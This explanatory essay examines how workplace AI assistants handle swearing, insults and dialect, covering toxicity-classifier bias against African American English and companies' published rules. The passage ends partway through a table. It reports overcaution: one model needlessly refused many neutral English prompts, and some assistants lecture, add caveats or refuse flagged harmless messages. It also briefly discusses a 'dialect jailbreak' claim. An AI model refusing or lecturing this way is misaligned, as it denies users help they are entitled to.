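# How a workplace AI assistant should respond to swearing, insults and idiom

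## What people are doing when they swear at work, and four ways to answer

A workplace AI assistant is a language model, a program that writes text in reply to text, built into the software people use for their jobs. It may appear in a chat window beside a spreadsheet, write code, or answer staff questions about leave and expenses. Pew Research Center (2026) found that about half of US adults now use AI chatbots, and Search Engine Journal reported from the same survey that 38% of employed adults use them for work tasks.

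The user is the person typing. The operator is the business that deploys the model in a product and sets its instructions; at work, that is often the employer or the employer's supplier. The operator usually puts these standing instructions in a system prompt, which the model receives before the user's first message.

Some users swear at the assistant, usually, it seems, because it has failed them. *Are you mean to your AI chatbot?* (NEWStalk 870, 2026) reports, using figures from the company Searchable, that 33% of American chatbot users had sworn at or insulted ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude in the past year, and that the chatbots got the most abuse when they did not do what people asked. Such failures are common. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of software developers, 41% said they often met AI agents that claimed to have finished a task while parts were missing or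 broken, and 39% said they often got output that looked plausible but was wrong.

Searchable counted 19.1 derogatory words in every 10,000 that Americans sent to chatbots. *Taboo language across the globe* (2024) cites an estimate that taboo words make up 0.5% of the words adults say aloud, or about 50 in 10,000. The comparison is rough because the two counts use different word lists, but it gives no reason to think that people swear more when talking to chatbots than to each other.

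### What the words do

Swear words are words that a culture treats as taboo, so merely using them can offend. *The power of swearing* (Stapleton, Beers Fägersten and colleagues, 2022) reviews what linguists, psychologists and physiologists know about their effects. An old distinction in that literature is between annoyance swearing, which relieves the speaker's stress, and social swearing, which builds a bond with the listener. Later schemes add abusive swearing, meant to insult, and stylistic swearing, meant to give a sentence more force. One swear word can fit several of these categories at once.

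People who swear at work most often say they do it for release. *Swearing at Work* (2017) interviewed 52 professionals in Britain, France and the United States, nearly all of them lawyers, doctors or business executives, in whose jobs swearing is supposedly frowned upon. Almost all admitted to swearing. They swore over ordinary things like a mistake, a frustrating meeting or an approaching deadline. One British sales director compared swearing after a hard negotiation to smoking a cigarette, something she needed before the next call.

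There is also laboratory evidence for a physical effect. In experiments that Stapleton and colleagues describe, people could hold a hand in ice water for longer while repeating a swear word than while repeating a neutral one, though those who swore a lot in daily life gained less. Neither these experiments nor the interviews show that swearing leaves an angry worker calmer, because the experiments concern physical pain and the interviews record what people believe about themselves.

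Swearing also adds emphasis. People remember swear words better than neutral words, and in tests they take longer to name the colour of the ink when the printed word is a swear word. Managers in the interviews deliberately swore to show that a job was urgent. An assistant that ignores an expletive may therefore miss information about a task's priority.

Solidarity is the least obvious function of swearing to an outsider. *Expletives as solidarity signals in FTAs on the factory floor* (Daly, Holmes and colleagues, 2004) drew on 35 hours of recorded talk in a New Zealand soap factory team and closely analysed a small number of exchanges, looking at the word "fuck" in complaints, refusals and whingeing. (An FTA, or face-threatening act, puts the other person's standing at risk, as a complaint or refusal can.) In an example from a later summary of the research, the University of Canterbury's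 *Expletives* (2025), a worker named Russell tells Lesia, who plans the shifts, that he is "fucking sick of this line". Earlier research had found that people soften complaints to colleagues, but these workers strengthened theirs. Within the team, swearing worked as a form of politeness, a sign that speaker and listener belonged together. The workers put complaints to outsiders quite differently.

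This is a close analysis of selected moments in one team, so it shows that swearing can work this way but gives little evidence of how often it does. Baruch and Jenkins (2007), in *Swearing at work and permissive leadership culture*, also argued from case studies that uncivil language can have a useful place at work, and they listed the size and representativeness of their sample as limitations.

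People also swear to attack or intimidate others. One American lawyer in *Swearing at Work* described screaming at clients and calling them assholes because "it wakes them up"; a French executive listed intimidating others among the uses of bad language. Even swearing with no target can harm people who overhear it. A distressed doctor's outburst led a secretary to file a formal complaint, and Stapleton and colleagues note that listeners may hear aggression in an expletive that wasn't aimed at anyone present.

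The professionals interviewed said that they swore face to face, with close colleagues, and kept it out of letters, emails and phone calls. Yet the chatbot figures show that people swear in chats with an assistant, which are also written and often on a company system. They probably do not think of these chats as correspondence. *Reasons for Swearing as a Form of Self-Talk in Sport and Exercise* (2025) describes annoyance swearing as an immediate release that usually happens in private, and typing at a program that has just broken a spreadsheet probably feels closer to that than to sending an email. If so, much of the swearing an assistant receives is not really addressed to anyone.

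### Five messages and three tests

Five invented examples cover most of what an assistant at work is likely to meet:

- (A) "This fucking macro wiped my sheet again. Fix it, I present at five."
- (B) "You useless idiot, that's the third wrong formula. Fix it."
- (C) "I'm going to kill Dave if he books another 8 a.m."
- (D) "This shit don't be loading the Q3 numbers. What I'm missing?"
- (E) Twenty turns of slurs at the assistant with no request.

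Three tests separate them: whom the words target, whether the message contains a request, and whether the hostility continues after a reply.

The first thing to identify is the target of the swearing. In message A, the user is swearing about a macro, a small script that automates steps in a spreadsheet. This is frustrated swearing, which is strong language about a situation or a fault, not aimed at a person or the assistant. The same distinction has come up in court. *Does Emotional Arousal Influence Swearing Fluency?* (Stephens and Zile, 2017) describes a British case in which a young man swore within earshot of police officers who were searching him for drugs. He was swearing about what was happening, not at the officers, and in 2011 the High Court ruled that police were unlikely to feel harassed by such language.

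A swear word is a poor guide to whether the user is attacking the assistant. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, searched 777,453 English conversations from 2023 for hostility toward the assistant. They had a language model check 78 of the messages their profanity patterns had flagged, and it classified only 9 as genuine hostility in the user's own voice. Their rules count quoted text, fiction and role-play as false alarms. The conversations came from a site where people try out and compare models, so the proportion in an office could well be different.

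Message D passes the same test as A because its target is whatever should be loading the third-quarter figures. "Shit" here means little more than "thing", and Hoey and colleagues (2020) note that swearing is more often nonliteral than literal. The message uses the grammar of African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak. In AAE, "don't be loading" means that something repeatedly fails to load, not that it failed once, which helps identify the fault. Software can misclassify both the word and the dialect as hostile.

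Message B is an insult, a demeaning remark aimed at the assistant or a person. It also contains a request, and the request test matters more here than the insult. Without its first three words, the message is a usable fault report: three formulas have failed, and the user wants a fourth that works. Message E contains no request, so there is nothing for a better answer to fix.

Sustained abuse cannot be identified from a first message, because it means repeated demeaning messages that both continue after a reply and no longer serve any task. In conversations with at least twelve user messages, Zeng and colleagues found that the share their patterns flagged for profanity, insults, threats or hate rose from 0.53% at the second message to 1.25% at the twelfth. They interpreted the rise as frustration building up over a session. A user who sends ten rude messages, each asking again for a formula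 that still does not work, has sent ten insults with requests, which is unpleasant but far from sustained abuse (E). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has adopted a similar boundary in its usage policy, which bans sustained, needless cruelty toward them but allows frustration, criticism and testing, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic Says You Can't Be Cruel to Claude Anymore* (2026).

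Message C is the hard one because the first two tests don't settle it. It targets a real person, Dave, and contains no request, but the same could be true of a literal threat, meaning a statement that the speaker intends to harm someone. The mismatch between the offence (an early meeting) and the penalty marks C as idiom, as does the absence of any plan, weapon, time or place. The third test helps a little. If the assistant offers to decline the meeting, an exasperated user will accept or grumble, while someone who means the threat may return to Dave and add details. A colleague would also know whether the two of them get on, but the assistant often has only the conversation to go by.

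### Four ways to answer

Suppose the assistant has now found that the formulas in message B kept failing because they covered only the first 200 rows. It could reply in any of four ways.

Mirroring means answering in the user's own style, whether that is formality, swearing, dialect or hostility. Part of that style is register, the level of formality and the vocabulary a speaker chooses for an occasion. People often mirror each other; one British executive in *Swearing at Work* said of colleagues who swear, "I match my language to their language." A mirrored reply to B might be, "Yeah, three duds in a row, bloody useless. It stopped at row 200, so use =SUM(D:D)." This reply copies the user's roughness but leaves out the attack, whereas a full mirror would call the user an idiot back.

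De-escalation is using words and actions to lower a person's anger so that the problem can be solved. An assistant that has given a user three wrong formulas might say, "Three wrong formulas would annoy anyone. They all stopped at row 200, but =SUM(D:D) adds up the whole column." The correction is as much a part of de-escalation as the sympathy, because sympathy followed by a fourth wrong formula would be unlikely to calm anyone.

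Ignoring the tone means answering the request as if the user had phrased it neutrally: "The earlier formulas stopped at row 200. Use =SUM(D:D)."

Refusal means declining to help, or making help depend on politer language, as in "I'll fix the formula once you ask me without the insults." Ending the conversation goes further and stops the user from sending more messages in that chat. It would be a strange answer to B, and the serious arguments about it concern cases like E.

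The first three replies contain the same correction and differ only in what surrounds it. So the choice among mirroring, de-escalating and ignoring the tone is mostly about manner, at least when the assistant has the right answer. A refusal also leaves the work undone, and in this case the user still has no formula.

### How an assistant differs from a colleague

Most intuitions about these replies come from dealings between people, and some of them do not apply well to an assistant. People who answer complaints for a living have to control their feelings while they work, and the strain of being insulted builds up over the day. Workplaces restrain abuse largely to protect them. An assistant does not tire as staff do, and it is uncertain whether it has interests that an insult could damage, so protecting the recipient is a weaker reason for an assistant to refuse, or at least a much less clear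 one. The reasons that concern other people, such as Dave or a co-worker reading the same screen, still apply in full.

An assistant also has to consider both the operator's system prompt and the user's wishes, so it can't decide alone to swear back, as a colleague could with a friend. An employer may want it to stay formal even if staff would happily have it swear along with them. The employer may also be able to store the conversation and read it later, so a curse that would have been forgotten if spoken in a corridor can stay on file with a name attached.

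## How software misreads dialect and idiom

Two of the invented messages are especially easy for software to misread: C, the joke about killing Dave, and D, the complaint that something "don't be loading" the Q3 numbers. A product may first run the message through a toxicity classifier, a program that scores how likely people are to judge a text rude, hateful or threatening. The language model then has to write an answer that fits what the user meant. The mistake can happen at either step. If the classifier misreads D, the product may block the message or raise an alert about the sender. If the language model misreads it, the user may get soothing words for anger they didn't feel, or help with some other problem.

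### How a toxicity classifier works

Developers usually start with a large collection of real texts, such as tweets or comments, and pay people (annotators) to label each one as toxic or harmless. They then train a model on the labelled texts, adjusting its internal numbers until its output matches the labels as closely as possible. The trained model can then give any new text a score, usually between 0 and 1. Whoever deploys it picks a threshold, say 0.5, and the software flags every message that scores higher. A false positive is a harmless message that the software flags.

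The labels are one source of bias. An annotator who has never heard "don't be loading" may take D for careless, angry writing and mark it as toxic. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) recounts the best-known evidence, from Sap and colleagues (2019). In widely used hate-speech datasets, features of AAE were correlated with toxic labels, and models trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in AAE. Annotators were significantly less likely to label the same tweets offensive when told which dialect they were probably in, so at least part of the problem was what the annotators didn't know.

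In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets and found the same bias in all of them. Ignorance of the dialect is only one cause. Annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic, according to Sabadin and colleagues' summary of *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021). That research also found that Perspective API, a popular toxicity detector, gave anti-Black language scores that were closer to the ratings of annotators with more racist beliefs. A detector trained on such labels could flag a Black employee's ordinary complaint and let through an insult aimed at the same person.

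Better labels would not remove the problem entirely, because a model can learn and amplify accidental correlations between AAE and abuse even from perfect labels, as *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) points out. If "shit" appears in many abusive training texts and few harmless ones, a model can reduce its total errors by raising the score whenever the word appears, regardless of its meaning. It would then be wrong about D, where "shit" means "thing". If the harmless texts also contain little AAE, the grammar of D can raise the score too.

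Changing the threshold doesn't fix a biased score. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) gives an example using toxic-bert, a widely used public classifier. The sentence "That Christian guy is pointing a gun at that lady" scored 0.68, and the same sentence with "Muslim" in place of "Christian" scored 0.90. A threshold of 0.70 flags only the second. A threshold of 0.95 would clear both but also let more real abuse through.

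### How large the dialect gap is

Ghimire also ran toxic-bert on 10,000 tweets in AAE and 10,000 in SAE (Standard American English, the variety most American schools and offices use). The average toxicity score was 0.279 for AAE and 0.148 for SAE, a ratio Ghimire reports as 1.8. The average score for "identity hate", which measures attacks on groups, was 0.046 for AAE and 0.005 for SAE, a reported ratio of 8.8.

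The larger ratio, for identity hate, is less worrying because both averages are tiny. The AAE tweets averaged 0.046, so at least nine in ten must have scored below 0.5. For toxicity, the median AAE tweet scored only about 0.05, so a minority of high-scoring tweets pulled the average up, and their content matters a lot. Ghimire assumed that all 20,000 tweets were harmless but acknowledged that some might not be. The two sets also contained different statements, rather than the same ones in two dialects. If the AAE set happened to contain more swearing, its average would be higher even if grammar had no effect on the classifier's scores.

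The benchmark shows that toxic-bert flags more tweets in African American English than in Standard American English at almost any threshold, but it doesn't isolate the effect of dialect. Ghimire tested only this older model, and its developers now recommend a successor.

Rating the same statement in different dialects gives a cleaner comparison. Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2025), in *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, took English statements that people had already rated for toxicity and produced versions in 60 language varieties, mostly with translation software and programs that apply a dialect's grammar rules. They then asked five language models to rate 380 of the statements in every variety on a scale from 1 to 5. Their consistency score is 100 when a dialect version always gets the same rating as the standard version. For English dialects, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 88.3 and Alibaba's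 much smaller Qwen2.5-7B scored 84.7. Those scores correspond to typical differences of about 0.5 and 0.6 points on the five-point scale, which are modest but enough to move some messages across a threshold.

Results were much worse in languages that the models handle poorly. GPT-4.1 usually overrated the toxicity of fewer than 10% of the harmless sentences in any variety, while Qwen did so for up to 59% of them in Sotho, a language of southern Africa. All five models also tended to rate hateful English sentences as less toxic after translation. Speakers of these languages could therefore face more false alarms and get less protection from abuse. Lucas, Murtagh and colleagues (2026) found in *DIA-HARM* that disinformation detectors also lost some accuracy on English dialects.

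A model's ratings can be consistent across dialects and still be wrong. Of the five models, GPT-4.1 had the steadiest ratings across dialects, but also the furthest from the human raters', by about 1.7 points on the five-point scale. A developer who checked only whether two dialects got equal scores would have judged it the best of the five.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Because abuse is rare, most of the messages that even an accurate classifier flags can be harmless. In an invented example, staff send an assistant 10,000 messages, and 100 of them (1%) are abusive. The classifier flags 90 of the abusive messages (90%), but it also flags 198 of the 9,900 harmless ones (2%). Only 90 of the 288 flagged messages, or 31%, are abusive.

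If the false-alarm rate is 4%, the classifier raises 396 wrong flags alongside the same 90 correct ones, and only 19% of its flags are correct. In general,

share of flags that are correct = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f),

where p is the share of messages that are abusive, c is the share of abuse that the classifier catches, and f is the false-alarm rate. When p is small, nearly all the messages are harmless, so even a low f produces more wrong flags than there are abusive messages to find.

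A buyer could easily miss this, because the classifier in the example is right about 97.9% of all messages at the lower false-alarm rate and 95.9% at the higher one, and both figures sound excellent. If the 2% rate applies to employees who write in SAE and the 4% rate to those who write in AAE, a harmless message in AAE is twice as likely to be flagged, and a flag on an AAE writer's message is weaker evidence of abuse than a flag on an SAE writer's. A manager who treats these flags alike will wrongly suspect AAE writers more often, without intending to.

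A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but also catch less abuse. If it cut the false-alarm rate to 0.5% and the share of abuse caught to 60%, about 55% of flags would be correct, but the classifier would miss 40 abusive messages instead of 10.

The assumed 1% rate of abusive messages may well be too high. Even late in long conversations, Zeng and colleagues' patterns flagged only around 1% of messages, and most of the profanity matches they checked weren't hostile. If only 0.1% of messages are abusive and the classifier's error rates stay the same, it raises about 200 wrong flags for every 9 correct ones, so about 4% of its flags are correct. An assistant that refused to help whenever a message was flagged would then mostly refuse people who weren't being abusive.

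### Dialect and the model that writes the answer

A language model can also treat dialect speakers worse without flagging anything. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) summarises research on possible sources of this bias. AAE makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets, partly because developers' filters for toxic or low-quality text remove AAE disproportionately. Developers then train the model further using reward models, which score candidate answers and often give lower scores to text in AAE.

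The best-known demonstration of the result is a 2024 *Nature* paper by Hofmann and colleagues, who showed language models the same content in African American English and Standard American English. They asked for judgements about the writer, including whether a hypothetical criminal should get life in prison or the death penalty. The models produced comparatively positive stereotypes about African Americans when prompts mentioned race openly, but negative judgements when only the dialect signalled race. The gap was widest in the newer models of the time, such as GPT-4.

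Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, tested something similar in ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. They paired 350 Wikipedia articles in seven German dialects with standard German versions and presented the two texts in each pair as the work of different writers. In one task, the model had to assign each writer one of two jobs to apply for, such as psychiatrist and farmworker. A bias score of 0 means no pattern, and 1 means the dialect writer always gets the stereotypical option. GPT-5 Mini scored 0.91 on decisions about education, or roughly 95 stereotypical choices in every 100.

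The models seem to have recognised the dialects and linked them to stereotypes about their speakers, rather than simply treating dialect as bad spelling. The researchers tested this by adding random errors to the standard German texts, and for most traits the models showed more bias against the dialect than against the errors.

It is less clear how much this matters for an assistant answering message D. A forced choice between two writers is a good way to reveal an association, but here the assistant has only one user, who is asking about a spreadsheet. The association would matter directly if a manager asked the assistant to compare two employees' written reports. In ordinary use it might lead to a simpler or more condescending explanation, though neither experiment measured that.

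*A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence about the quality of answers. The researchers sent Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, 720 prompts in Standard American English (SAE) and five other varieties of English, with and without capitals, punctuation and typos. Rufus's answers were significantly more often wrong when prompts were in African American English, Indian English or Singaporean English than when they were in SAE.

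Much of the problem came from leaving out a form of "to be". When a question about a specific product included the verb, as in "Is this jacket machine washable?", Rufus got it wrong in 6 of 108 cases (6%). When the question left the verb out, as AAE grammar allows ("This jacket machine washable?"), in 25 of 36 cases (69%) Rufus searched for other products instead of answering. These were ordinary questions with no swearing, and nothing suggests that a safety filter was involved. Message D carries a similar risk because its question, "What I'm missing?", doesn't follow the usual SAE word order.

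A program generated these prompts by applying grammar rules, so real speakers of the dialects might phrase things differently. Amazon may have changed Rufus since. A failure this narrow should be fairly easy to fix. A company can look for such failures in its own assistant by rewriting common questions and comparing the answers.

Dialect can also change how a model classifies the user's mood. Wu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, translated 17,479 real tweets from African American English (AAE) into Standard American English (SAE) and asked six open models to label each version as positive, negative or neutral. Depending on the model, the label changed for 15% to 53% of the pairs. The translation might have altered the meaning, so the researchers also translated the SAE versions back into AAE and kept only natural-sounding examples where both AAE versions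 got the same label. The label still changed between AAE and SAE for 13% to 48% of those.

The top of that range probably overstates the effect of dialect. Llama-3.1-70B, the model with the most changes, often gave different labels even to two AAE versions of the same tweet, so some of its disagreement is inconsistency. Google's Gemma-3 was much more consistent, so its 13% is better evidence of a dialect effect. At that rate, an assistant that decides whether to offer sympathy by estimating how upset the user is would misjudge a noticeable number of people because of their grammar.

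The "correcting" in the title refers to another test. Given the first half of a tweet in AAE, all six models assigned a higher probability to an SAE ending than to an AAE one. Negative concord, as in "ain't nobody", had the strongest effect, while markers such as the "be" in message D had a weaker one. When the models chose between the two endings in a multiple-choice question, however, Gemma-3 picked the AAE ending 63% of the time. A preference for SAE endings matters most when an assistant edits or continues an employee's own text, because the assistant can replace the employee's voice without asking. The preference doesn't show that the model misunderstood the first half of the tweet.

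### Does dialect make refusals more likely?

Haq and Saldías found little sign that models refuse more requests written in AAE, as one would expect if they treated the dialect as suspicious. They gave two open models the openings of 2,219 Wikipedia sentences about gender, race, religion or politics and asked for a one-sentence completion. Some prompts stated the user's identity ("I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive"), some gave the instruction in AAE or Singaporean English, and some gave it in standard English with no biography. Qwen-3-VL-8B refused nothing. Gemma-3-12B gave evasive replies to 630 prompts from the user who said he was Black, 116 in AAE and 95 in standard English with no biography.

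In percentages, that is about 28%, 5% and 4%. Haq and Saldías call the drop from the stated identity to the dialect a "dialect jailbreak", meaning that dialect gets users past the model's safety training. But evasive replies were also rare in the control condition, which used standard English and no biography, so most of the drop probably came from leaving the biography out. The rates for AAE and plain standard English hardly differed.

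Even the 630 may not be refusals in the usual sense. Nearly all the evasive replies were requests for the full prompt or similar, and only 38 of the 1,743 failures across all conditions were outright refusals. The AAE condition also used a single instruction, beginning "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", which the researchers adapted from descriptions of the dialect. The experiment offers some reassurance that AAE grammar alone doesn't trigger refusals in this model, but it didn't include swearing, and D has both AAE grammar and swearing.

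### Slurs, friendly insults and figurative threats

Dialect is one case of a wider problem, which is that the same words can be harmless in one context and hostile in another. Sabadin and colleagues illustrate this with pairs from HateCheck, a public set of test sentences. For example, "That's a great fucking idea" and "What is it with you fucking women?" share a swear word, but only the second is an attack. When Röttger and colleagues, who built HateCheck, tested four detectors in 2021, the detectors handled harmless swearing almost perfectly, so message A, where the user swears at a macro, was already an easy case then. The detectors did much worse with language that belongs to a particular group. They got only about 18% to 40% of cases right for reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use among themselves without hostility.

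More recent detectors still struggle. Sabadin and colleagues ran five open systems on harmless sentences that look like hate and on hateful statements that contain no slurs or swearing, in eleven languages. Three of the five were guard models, which are language models that developers train to screen what users send to an assistant. This is how the three did in English:

| Guard model | Harmless look-alikes flagged | Hateful statements missed |
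|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, small | 41.3% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3Guard, larger | 26.2% | 8.6% |
| PolyGuard | 60.7% | 0.7% |

PolyGuard caught almost all the hate, but it also flagged most of the harmless sentences. The small Qwen3Guard model flagged 52% of the reclaimed slurs. Error rates in an office should differ, because the test sentences are deliberately difficult and few employees write anything like them. Developers also built the guard models to screen requests for harmful content, not to detect hate speech. Two of the three researchers work for a company that sells the kind of safety system they recommend, but the models and sentences are public, so anyone can check the results.

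Friendly insults raise the same difficulty. Sabadin and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which a toxicity detector rated many well-known drag queens' Twitter accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Much of the drag queens' language was mock impoliteness, insults that people trade to show closeness and to practise coping with real hostility. Coworkers trade friendly insults too, as they did in the New Zealand soap factory. An employee might ask an assistant to "write something rude for Tom's leaving card, he's a lazy old bastard and we'll miss him." Here, "we'll miss him" shows that the insult is affectionate, but in many messages nothing in the text reveals the friendship that makes the insult harmless.

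Figurative threats like C depend on context in much the same way. A detector that relies on vocabulary would react to "kill" next to a person's name, although "killing it", "killing time" and "my boss will kill me" are everyday office phrases. In Ghimire's benchmark the average "threat" score was below 0.01 for both dialects, which shows that dialect alone seldom makes toxic-bert flag a threat. But none of the tests described here measured how often software mistakes figurative uses of "kill" for threats.

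The closest evidence on recent commercial models concerns needless refusals, where a model declines a harmless request because it looks harmful. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini on neutral prompts about various groups of people, in English and Swahili. GPT-5.2 refused 169 of the English prompts and none of the Swahili ones. It refused 17.8% of the English prompts containing "Black person". Gemini refused no prompts in either language.

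If GPT-5.2 had responded to the prompts' meaning, it should have refused about equally often in both languages. Certain English words probably triggered the refusals, as the researchers also concluded, though they could not inspect the model to confirm it. Gemini had no such refusals, which shows that they are avoidable. If group names alone can trigger a model's refusals, it seems likely that "kill" could too. That is an extrapolation, though, and developers have had an obvious reason to fix "kill" first, because programmers ask how to kill processes all the time.

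The assistant can't refuse C itself, strictly speaking, because the user hasn't asked for anything. The more likely mistake is to treat the joke as a crisis and reply with a warning about violence and perhaps a helpline number. That would annoy someone who only wanted to complain about a meeting, and it could leave an alarming exchange on an employer's system.

### Do large models now read context well enough?

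This problem may be going away. Older classifiers did little more than match words, while a modern language model processes the whole sentence and the conversation around it, so it is unlikely to treat "this fucking macro" as abuse.

There is a good deal of truth in this. *Who Speaks Matters* (2025) found that adding dialect features to a text often changed whether language models classified it as hate speech, but that larger models changed their answers less. In Sabadin and colleagues' tests, larger guard models were also much better at telling hate from harmless look-alikes. Their measure was the chance that a randomly chosen hateful statement scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so that 0.5 is no better than guessing. Across nine of the eleven languages, it rose from 0.65 for the small guard model to 0.81 for the two larger ones. The best English result was 0.87, against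 0.99 for human annotators. (The English test kept only sentences on which most annotators had agreed, which flatters the humans.)

But larger models can also stereotype more. When Bui and colleagues compared smaller and larger models from the same family, the larger one showed more bias against texts in dialect in all 22 of the decision-task comparisons where the difference was statistically significant. A model has to recognise Bavarian before it can apply a stereotype about Bavarians, and larger models are presumably better at recognising it. The ability that helps an assistant understand "don't be loading" also gives it more information for inferring who is writing.

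Improvement has also been uneven. In Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters, the larger guard models did little or no better than the small one, and all performed close to chance. A company that buys the latest language model may still put an older classifier in front of it, which can block messages that the newer model would have interpreted better.

The newest models in these studies are GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 Mini, and OpenAI has released stronger ones since. Today's best models probably understand messages like C and D nearly every time. There is much less reason to assume that they treat the writers of those messages equally, because the available evidence suggests that unequal treatment gets worse as models get larger.

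Even the most skilled reader also can't always judge a message from its words alone. Sabadin and colleagues imagine the message "don't tell your mum about our chats" being sent to a 13-year-old, once by a strange adult and once by the child's older sister, who is planning a surprise present. A reader can tell which message is dangerous only by knowing the relationship. An assistant has a similar problem with Message C, because the sentence reads the same whether Dave is an old friend or reported the user to HR last week.

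### Reading messages C and D

The "be" in message D marks a repeated failure, which suggests a lasting cause such as a broken link, a wrong file path or missing permissions, rather than a brief network problem. With "What I'm missing?", the user is asking the assistant to find the cause. Nothing in the message is hostile, so the assistant doesn't need to calm the user down or comment on their language.

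If the assistant still needs to ask something, it should ask about the spreadsheet, such as where the Q3 numbers come from or what error appears. If it isn't sure it has understood the dialect, it can put its interpretation into the answer, for example "If this happens every time you open the file, check the link to the source first." The user can correct that in a few words without having to explain how they talk.

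Developers can test for dialect errors by rewriting D in SAE without the swearing, as "The Q3 numbers keep failing to load. What am I missing?", and comparing the assistant's answers to the two versions. Both answers should give the same diagnosis. If the plain version gets a list of likely causes and the original gets sympathy or a reminder about respectful language, the assistant is responding to the dialect or the swear word instead of the problem.

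That test doesn't help with C, which is already in standard English and has no swearing. A careful reader would infer that C is a joke and respond to the complaint, perhaps by offering to decline the meeting or suggest a later time. Nearly everyone who writes such a sentence is joking, so an assistant that always asked "Do you mean that literally?" would question a great many irritated people for each real threat it found.

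The assistant should ask what the user means when something in the conversation makes the literal reading more plausible and the answer would change what it does next. If the user goes on to ask which evenings Dave works alone, or writes that Dave "won't be coming in on Monday", the assistant should withhold the information and ask directly, for instance, "Are you thinking about hurting Dave?" A user who was joking can clear that up in one line. Dialect should make no difference. "Imma kill Dave if he book another 8 a.m." is the same joke as "I'm going to kill Dave if he books another 8 a.m." and should get the same reply.

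## What AI companies' published rules say about rude users

An assistant's reply to a message depends partly on what its developer wants from it. Some AI companies publish a character specification, a document describing how their models should behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which Anthropic published in January 2026, describes the values and conduct the company wants from its Claude models. Anthropic uses the text in training and treats it as the final authority on Claude's character. OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec.

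Anthropic also publishes the system prompts for its own chat website and phone apps, which contain detailed instructions on swearing and rude users. Anthropic's *system prompts*, an archive that ends in October 2025, says that updates to these prompts do not apply to the API, through which other businesses build Claude into their products. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) adds in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* that Anthropic does not publish the prompts for Claude Code or Claude Cowork, its tools for programmers and office workers. An assistant that an employer builds on Claude therefore has Claude's training but not these instructions. The prompts are mainly useful to that employer as a guide to what Anthropic considers good manners.

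The constitution has fewer detailed instructions because it generally favours good judgement over strict rules. Askell and Carlsmith worry that training a model on a narrow rule can affect its wider character. They give the example of a rule always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, which might teach Claude that it cares more about covering itself than about the person. A rule always to ask for politeness before helping could similarly make a model touchy about tone in general.

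### May the assistant swear?

Until October 2025, Anthropic told Claude never to curse unless the person asked it to or cursed themselves, and to be reticent even then. The condition is stricter in Anthropic's *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.5* (2026), a Spanish page containing two prompts in English, the earlier from November 2025. The person now has to ask, or curse "a lot" themselves, and Claude should still curse only sparingly.

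Message A, about the macro that wiped a sheet, contains one swear word. The old rule allowed Claude to swear in reply to that, but the newer rule requires "a lot" of swearing. One word is hardly a lot, so Claude should fix the macro in clean language. Message B contains an insult, "useless idiot", but no swear words, and neither version of the rule lets Claude answer an insult with profanity.

Anthropic doesn't define "a lot". Someone who uses "shit" to mean "thing", as in message D, could swear "a lot" by any reasonable definition in a long conversation without being angry or wanting the assistant to swear back.

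OpenAI's rule is somewhat stricter. The February 2025 edition of the Model Spec, which OpenAI has since revised, says the assistant should use profanity only in creative work or when a user specifically asks for it. A user's own heavy swearing doesn't count as asking. The assistant may use slang sparingly, or more freely in small talk or when the user prompts it. Both companies let users ask for crude language outright, so they differ only over users who swear constantly but never ask for it.

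### How should it treat a stressed user?

In an example from the constitution similar to message A, a user tells Claude that their boss will fire them if they can't fix their code. The constitution suggests that Claude might notice the stress and consider whether to address it, out of care for the user's long-term wellbeing and without paternalism. Claude doesn't have to mention the stress, and a working macro may be the most caring response to someone who presents at five.

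They also list common faults of overcautious assistants, including lecturing when nobody asked, adding needless caveats and assuming bad intent on little evidence. A reply to A would be lecturing if it opened with advice about staying calm or closed with a paragraph on the importance of backups. One sentence about recovering the lost sheet would not be, because the user probably wants it back. OpenAI likewise tells its models not to be condescending or patronising.

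Anthropic's system prompts go into more detail about sympathy. *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026) and *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) tell Claude not to make claims about a user's mental state. Anthropic also warns against reflective listening, or repeating a person's feelings back to them, when this would make a bad experience worse. The autumn 2026 prompts in *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) add that Claude should generally not quote or paraphrase the user's message, because this can seem rude.

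Together, these instructions mostly rule out the standard customer-service opening, "I understand how frustrated you are that your macro wiped your sheet." It names a feeling the user hasn't named and repeats a fact they already know. "Here's the quickest fix before five" avoids both problems and still shows that the assistant noticed the deadline. "Three wrong formulas would annoy anyone", the opening of the de-escalating reply to message B, is borderline because it repeats the complaint but doesn't tell the user how they feel.

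However, Anthropic tells Opus 5 to put a person's wellbeing ahead of the task when they are in crisis or expressing distress, because a fluent answer to the question can still do harm in such conversations. Read broadly, this instruction covers message A, and the user would get concern about their state of mind while time ran out. A narrower reading is more natural because the instruction opens a section on self-harm, eating disorders and mental health crises. Still, "distress" has no clear lower limit, and a model could apply the instruction to someone having an ordinary bad afternoon.

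### What does it owe a rude user?

Anthropic has changed its instructions on this several times in two years:

| Date of prompt | Model | What Claude should do |
|---|---|---|
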